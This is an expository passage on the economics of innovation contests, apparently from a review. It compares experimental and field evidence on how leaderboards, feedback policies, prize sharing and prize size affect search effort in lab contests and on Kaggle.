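In experiments on all-pay auctions and Tullock's lottery contest, participants usually spend more than the equilibrium predicts. In search contests, participants have spent more than predicted in some cases and less in others.

One possible reason is that a bidder commits all her money at once, whereas a searcher pays for one draw at a time and can stop as soon as she finds something good. The decision may also be easier, since Hudja and colleagues' screens showed each student the probability that her next draw would improve her score (or beat the leader, if there was a leaderboard), and she only had to judge whether that chance was worth $1. None of these search experiments had the same people play a lottery contest too, so we can't tell which difference matters.

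Limits on spending also affect which mistakes are possible. When the equilibrium is not to draw at all, as with the smallest prize in Hamburg, every mistake is excessive search. When players should use nearly all their draws, most mistakes reduce search. But random mistakes can't explain everything, because students in the four-player leaderboard contests made only 15 draws on average, and they would have averaged 20 if they had decided each draw by tossing a coin.

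### Showing the scores

A leaderboard lets a trailing player see how much she has to beat. Hudja and colleagues work out what two players should do in the last period. Let F be the quantile of the leading score. If the leader doesn't draw, the trailing player's draw wins with probability 1 − F, so it is worth its cost when

W(1 − F) > c

The leader has less to gain. If the trailing player draws, a draw by the leader changes the outcome only when both draws beat the current score and the leader's is the better of the two. This has probability (1 − F)²/2, so the leader should draw when

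W(1 − F)² / 2 > c

With a prize of $10 and a cost of $1, both players should draw if the leading score is below 6.4. Between 6.4 and 18.4, only the trailing player should draw, and above 18.4 neither should.

In equilibrium, there are about two fewer draws over the full ten periods with a leaderboard than without one, and the average winning score is 21.84 instead of 23.42. The students also made fewer draws when they could see the leading score, and their winning scores were lower. But they cut back less than predicted, because trailing students were slow to give up. In the second period, when the leading score was above 15, trailing students drew 56 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent in equilibrium.

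Fewer draws are not necessarily a disadvantage. Without a leaderboard, a player with a poor score keeps paying for draws that are unlikely to improve the best result, even if her rival already has an excellent score. In equilibrium, hiding the scores adds 1.58 points to the winning score and $2.02 to the cost of search, so it benefits the sponsor and players combined only if a point is worth more than $1.28. The sponsor pays $10 either way, so it prefers to hide the scores whatever a point is worth.

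Bossard and colleagues study how the effect of feedback depends on the prize by comparing three policies for a two-stage contest: players learn nothing about their rival, learn only who is ahead, or see both results. Let ρ be the cost of the second draw divided by the prize. A leader draws again if her result is below quantile 1 − √(2ρ), whether or not she sees her rival's result. A trailing player who knows only the ranking draws again if her own result is below quantile 1 − 2ρ. At that threshold, a draw that beats her own result has an even chance of also beating the leader's. If she sees the leader's result, she draws again if that result is below quantile 1 − ρ.

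The table shows the approximate predictions from these rules alongside the rates from the paper's regression estimates. The predictions treat quality as continuous, but the experiment used whole numbers, so the exact predictions differ slightly.

| Prize | Nothing shown: predicted / observed | Ranking shown: predicted / observed | Results shown: predicted / observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% / 60% | 63% / 60% | 56% / 58% |
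| 40 | 40% / 45% | 42% / 41% | 32% / 46% |
| 20 | 0% / 40% | 0% / 35% | 12% / 42% |

In theory, a large prize brings the most search when everything is hidden, a moderate prize when the ranking is shown, and a small prize when the results are shown. With a small prize, players need encouragement, and a trailing player may get it from learning that the leader's result is poor. With a large prize, she would probably have searched again anyway, so the main effect of seeing the leader's result is to discourage her when that result is very good.

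The experiment only partly supports this. When students could see both results, their search depended less on the prize, as predicted. But hiding everything was never clearly better, and the only clear difference between policies at a given prize was at a prize of 20, where showing the results led to more search than showing the ranking.

The main surprise was that students who saw both results searched more when the results were close. Every draw was independent, so a student trailing a 7 had to beat it whether her own result was a 6 or a 2. A small gap would have been a reason to search more if each draw had built on the last. Perhaps a close contest made students more eager to win.

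Bossard and colleagues look for the policy that produces the most search. But if the prize is already above the efficient level, it may be better for a sponsor to choose a policy that discourages search.

### When nobody knows whether success is possible

Hiding results can have another advantage when the innovation may be impossible. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Contests for Experimentation*, study contests in which each attempt either succeeds or fails, so there is no best result to find. If players see that their rivals have failed, they become more pessimistic and may give up.

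Deck and Kimbrough (2017), in *Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation*, tested a two-player version of the theory. The prize was $40, and each of up to two attempts cost $6. There was an 80 percent chance that success was possible. Suppose that in that case each attempt succeeds with probability 0.75, and that both players try once. Whether a player who has failed should try again depends on the rules:

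- If results are public and the first success takes the whole prize, she tries again only if her rival has failed too. The chance that success is possible has then fallen to 20 percent. If she succeeds, she can expect $25, because her rival may succeed at the same time and share the prize. A second attempt is therefore worth 0.2 × 0.75 × 25 = $3.75, so she gives up.
- If results are hidden and everyone who succeeds shares the prize equally, there is a 37.5 percent chance that her rival has already succeeded. In that case success is certainly possible, and another attempt is worth 0.75 × 20 = $15. Otherwise it is worth $3.75. The average is $7.97, so she tries again.
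- If results are hidden but the first success takes everything, she earns nothing when her rival has already succeeded. A second attempt is worth only $2.34, so she gives up.

According to the theory, a contest should therefore hide results only if the players also share the prize. Sharing pays a player when her rival has shown that success is possible, which is when she is most likely to succeed.

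Deck and Kimbrough had 56 participants at the University of Alaska Anchorage draw poker chips from a bag, where a green chip meant success. With the probabilities above, participants who had failed were about 60 percentage points more likely to try again under hidden results and a shared prize than under public results with a single winner. This agrees with the theory, but hiding the results also led to many more second attempts when the whole prize went to the first success, although the theory predicts none.

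When each attempt had only a 25 percent chance of success, the theory predicted that public results with a single winner would do better than hidden results with a shared prize. Deck and Kimbrough found no significant difference. This is weak evidence against the theory, because a second attempt cost $6 and was worth $6.06 under one set of rules and $5.86 under the other, a difference few people would notice.

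Participants also made many attempts that were plainly not worthwhile. When the chance of success was 5 percent, a first attempt was worth less than $2, yet two-thirds of participants entered. The design may have contributed, since participants had to cross out a contest on the form to stay out of it.

More attempts are useful only if players would otherwise give up too soon. Halac and colleagues find that a contest with public results and a single winner produces the right amount of effort if the prize equals the full value of the innovation. In races where firms choose their speed, such a prize makes them work too fast. In Halac and colleagues' model, delay does no harm and working faster doesn't raise the cost of an attempt, so the prize only has to make players stop at the right time. Hiding results and sharing the prize can help a sponsor who cannot afford to offer that much.

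### Programming and prediction contests

Outside the laboratory, researchers have studied online contests, which record every entry and its score. *Performance Responses to Competition across Skill-Levels in Rank Order Tournaments* uses data on 2,775 contestants in 755 contests to write software algorithms. The organizers assigned contestants at random, so contestants could not choose contests with more or fewer rivals. Most contestants performed worse when they had more rivals, but the most skilled performed better.

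In a search contest with a deadline, an extra rival can also encourage search. Something similar may explain why the best programmers improved. A programmer who could beat two rivals with her first working solution may need a better one to beat ten. But the programmers differed in ability as well as luck, and their scores don't measure how much time they spent.

Lemus and Marshall (2018), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, studied 55 contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. They estimated a model of contestants' behavior, used it to simulate contests with different feedback, prizes and entry rules, and found that feedback made the most difference. Lemus and Marshall (2020) added an experiment with student competitions and concluded that a public leaderboard improves results on average. Bossard and colleagues cite Lemus and Marshall's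 estimate that Kaggle would receive 21 percent fewer submissions without its leaderboard.

This seems to contradict the Purdue experiment, in which a leaderboard reduced search. Bossard and colleagues suggest that the size of the prize relative to the cost of an attempt explains the difference. In their model, the second draw costs a tenth of the largest prize, as in the two-player contest at Purdue, and they predict that hiding results brings the most search at that ratio. Kaggle's prizes may be small compared with the work involved. In Lemus and Marshall's simulations, too, the leaderboard adds more submissions when costs are high relative to the prize.

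The length of the contest may matter as well. Hudja and colleagues calculate that, with enough periods, a leaderboard would lead to more draws in their contest instead of fewer. Kaggle contestants can also join late and build on their earlier entries, which the students at Purdue could not do.

Neither the programming study nor the Kaggle studies measure the efficient prize. To measure it, a researcher would need to know what an attempt costs, including attempts that contestants never submit, and how much a more accurate prediction is worth to the sponsor. A leaderboard shows the winner's lead over the runner-up, but even a sponsor who knew what that lead was worth could use it only as a rough guide to the efficient prize, because Kaggle contestants have a deadline, can see one another's scores and can improve on their own work.
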